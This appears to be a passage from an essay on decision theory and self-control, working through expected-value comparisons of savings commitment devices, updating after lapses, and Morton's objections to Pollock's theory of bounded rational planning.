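Pollock's question about how the predictor works is also useful outside Newcomb's problem. A landlord may judge a prospective tenant by her references, her job or her manner. The tenant needs to estimate how often he would accept someone who will pay the rent, and how often someone who won't. If the two rates are nearly equal, his forecast gives her little reason to be reliable, although her later reputation may still give her one.

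CDT counts an act's effects on forecasts that other people have yet to make. If a landlord has already accepted a tenant and will never deal with her or speak of her again, updateless reasoning can still give her a reason to pay. Both kinds of reasoning depend on how landlords judge tenants. Christiano's rule of acting as if everyone would know avoids having to estimate this by assuming perfect prediction. The rule is easy to apply but can require large sacrifices where people predict one another badly.

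### What thinking costs

Weirich's general advice is to weigh the burden of making a decision along with the decision's other disadvantages, which is ordinary expected-value reasoning. When a person under temptation deliberates, she uses time and also risks reaching the wrong answer.

Suppose a saver could reconsider every month whether to leave her money alone. In the 8% of months with a real emergency, this would save her $120. In 20% of the other months, it would lead her to make an unnecessary withdrawal and lose $60. Reconsidering would gain her an average of 0.08 × $120 = $9.60 a month and cost her 0.92 × 0.20 × $60 = $11.04, not counting her time, so she would do better never to reconsider than to do it every month. It would be better still to reconsider only when she has a garage bill or a letter from her employer, since she would have no such document for most temptations.

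She can choose her conditions for release in the same way, by comparing expected values beforehand to see which exceptions are worth allowing. Updateless reasoning supports keeping to that comparison later. The conditions also need to be easy to check, because people are good at inventing excuses.

### Choosing the device

Once a person has these estimates, she can choose a device by comparing expected values. For example, a saver might lapse in 40% of months and lose $60 each time. A hard lock would cut her lapses to 10% of months, but in the 8% of months with an emergency, being unable to reach her money would cost her $150. With a softer lock that a friend can open, she would lapse in 15% of months, and each emergency would cost her $30. Either lock costs $2 a month.

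| Average monthly cost | No device | Hard lock | Lock a friend can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | $24.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| Emergencies | $0 | $12.00 | $2.40 |
| Price of the lock | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $24.00 | $20.00 | $13.40 |
| Gain from the lock | | $4.00 | $10.60 |

The softer lock prevents fewer lapses but leaves her $6.60 a month better off than the hard one. A person who never lapsed would gain the full $24 without any lock, so no device could be worth more than $24 to this saver.

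Now suppose she has misjudged how often she lapses without a lock. If the hard lock always prevents three-quarters of her lapses and the softer one five-eighths, the monthly gains are as follows:

| Lapse rate without a lock | Hard lock | Lock a friend can open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$9.50 | −$0.65 | no device |
| 20% | −$5.00 | +$3.10 | softer lock |
| 40% | +$4.00 | +$10.60 | softer lock |
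| 60% | +$13.00 | +$18.10 | softer lock |

The hard lock is better than no lock only if the saver lapses in more than about 31% of months. For the softer lock, the threshold is only about 12%. If she thinks her rate is 10% when it is really 40%, she will refuse both locks and forgo $10.60 a month. If she makes the opposite mistake and chooses the softer lock, she loses 65 cents a month. If she thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely, the softer lock gains her about $5 a month on average, and the hard lock loses her $2.75. So she can choose well without knowing her lapse rate precisely.

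In this example, misjudging her usual lapse rate could not make the hard lock the better of the two, but misjudging other things could. With her usual rate at 40%, the hard lock is better if her friend gives way so easily that she lapses in more than 26% of months, or if emergencies come in fewer than 2.5% of months. So she may learn more by finding out how firm her friend is than by studying her own willpower.

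### After a lapse

Under expected-value reasoning, the $60 she has lost is gone, and the lapse matters for her next choice only if it changes her forecast or her future behaviour. Suppose she expected to lapse in 15% of months with the softer lock, and gave that forecast the weight of ten months' experience. Two lapses in the first six months would raise her estimate to (1.5 + 2) / 16, or about 22%, so she should keep the softer lock. Three would raise it to about 28%, which is above the 26% threshold, so she should change to the hard lock.

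This response is much milder than concluding from one lapse that she has no self-control. The need to guard against that conclusion comes from psychology, because arithmetic can't show that people tend to draw it. As a safeguard, updateless reasoning suggests deciding beforehand what to do after each number of lapses, so she doesn't have to choose a response while she is ashamed of herself.

Pollock adds a reason to keep the repair small: if every new problem meant starting again from the beginning, he would have to replan his entire life to make a sandwich. A planetary rover that finds a chasm in its path should change its route and leave its other plans alone. Likewise, a saver who has withdrawn money she meant to keep should examine the lock on her account before she reconsiders her other plans.

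### When the theory is too hard to follow

This demands a lot of someone who can't get out of bed for a run. Morton objects to Pollock on similar grounds. An agent who takes her limits into account when deciding has more to work out than an ideal agent, and may lack the capacity to do it. To choose a paperback at an airport, she would have to see each book as part of a plan and compare the plans within an outline of a large part of her life.

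Morton admits that this is partly unfair, because Pollock argues at each stage that the calculations are manageable. Pollock also has evidence that limited agents can find good plans without surveying every possibility. In one of his puzzles, 300 blocks sit on a table, and pushing a block's button costs $2. A clean block always comes off the table and pays $100, but half the blocks are greasy and come off only 10% of the time. The player has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to look at the table. Pollock reports that everyone he asked quickly saw that the best plan was to push each button once without looking, which is worth 300 × ($55 − $2) = $15,900 on average. None of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the puzzle.

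Morton's main complaint is that Pollock doesn't justify calculating detailed choices so carefully while leaving the overall plan of life so loose. He also worries that Pollock overlooks the slips people make in following a method, and this worry matters more for commitment than the first. A routine that saves memory and time may be easier to get wrong. Morton distinguishes methods that would work if people followed them from methods that people can profitably try to follow. He sees the same danger in ideal theories and compares following them to asking what Jesus would do, since Jesus could expose himself to temptations that the rest of us should avoid.

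A theory can meet this objection by treating its own procedures as plans that people may fail to carry out. Suppose the saver could recalculate the best arrangement every month, gaining $12 if she does it correctly and losing $5 if she makes a mistake. If she makes a mistake 30% of the time, recalculating is worth 0.7 × $12 − 0.3 × $5 = $6.90. She should keep the softer lock without further thought, because that is worth $10.60.

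She also doesn't have to do all the work herself. A bank or a researcher can find out how often savers lapse, and she can review the arrangement once a year with her friend. When she is tempted, she has to remember only that the money stays where it is unless she has a bill to show her friend.

This answer concedes a good deal to Morton, because the person ends up following a few simple rules and may not know the calculation behind them. Morton (2010), in *Human bounds*, would go further and give up rules for coping with one's limits. He prefers to describe situations that limited agents can hope to reach and the virtues that help them get there. Knowing when to distrust oneself may be such a virtue, and no formula can replace it entirely. But a person who lacks it can still follow a rule that tells her to have her friend hold the key, so rules remain useful to the people who most need help.

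### Deciding how to decide

Weighing the effort of thinking against its benefits leads to a regress. If the saver should think about her savings only when it is worth the effort, she first has to decide whether it is. That decision also takes thought, so she has to decide whether to make it, and so on. Morton adds that someone might maximise expected utility once, early in life, and conclude that she should never do it again.

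The amounts at stake shrink quickly as the regress continues. If working out the best lock would take an hour, deciding not to do it can save at most that hour, so the decision is worth only a few minutes, and deciding whether to spend those minutes is worth a few seconds. If each stage takes a tenth as long as the one before, the endless series adds less than seven minutes to the hour. In practice, she can stop the regress at once with a habit, such as giving an hour a year to any large recurring expense and no thought to small ones.

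This doesn't prove that the saver's habit is the best one, and looking for a proof would restart the regress, but she can act without one. Weirich distinguishes between using expected utility as a procedure for making decisions and as a standard for evaluating them, even after they are made. The saver can follow her habit as a procedure and occasionally judge it by its results.

The same distinction makes a decision never to maximise again less alarming, since the standard would still apply to the person's life afterwards. But once she had stopped calculating, she would need some other way to notice that things were going badly. Either a count of her lapses or a friend willing to tell her would be enough.
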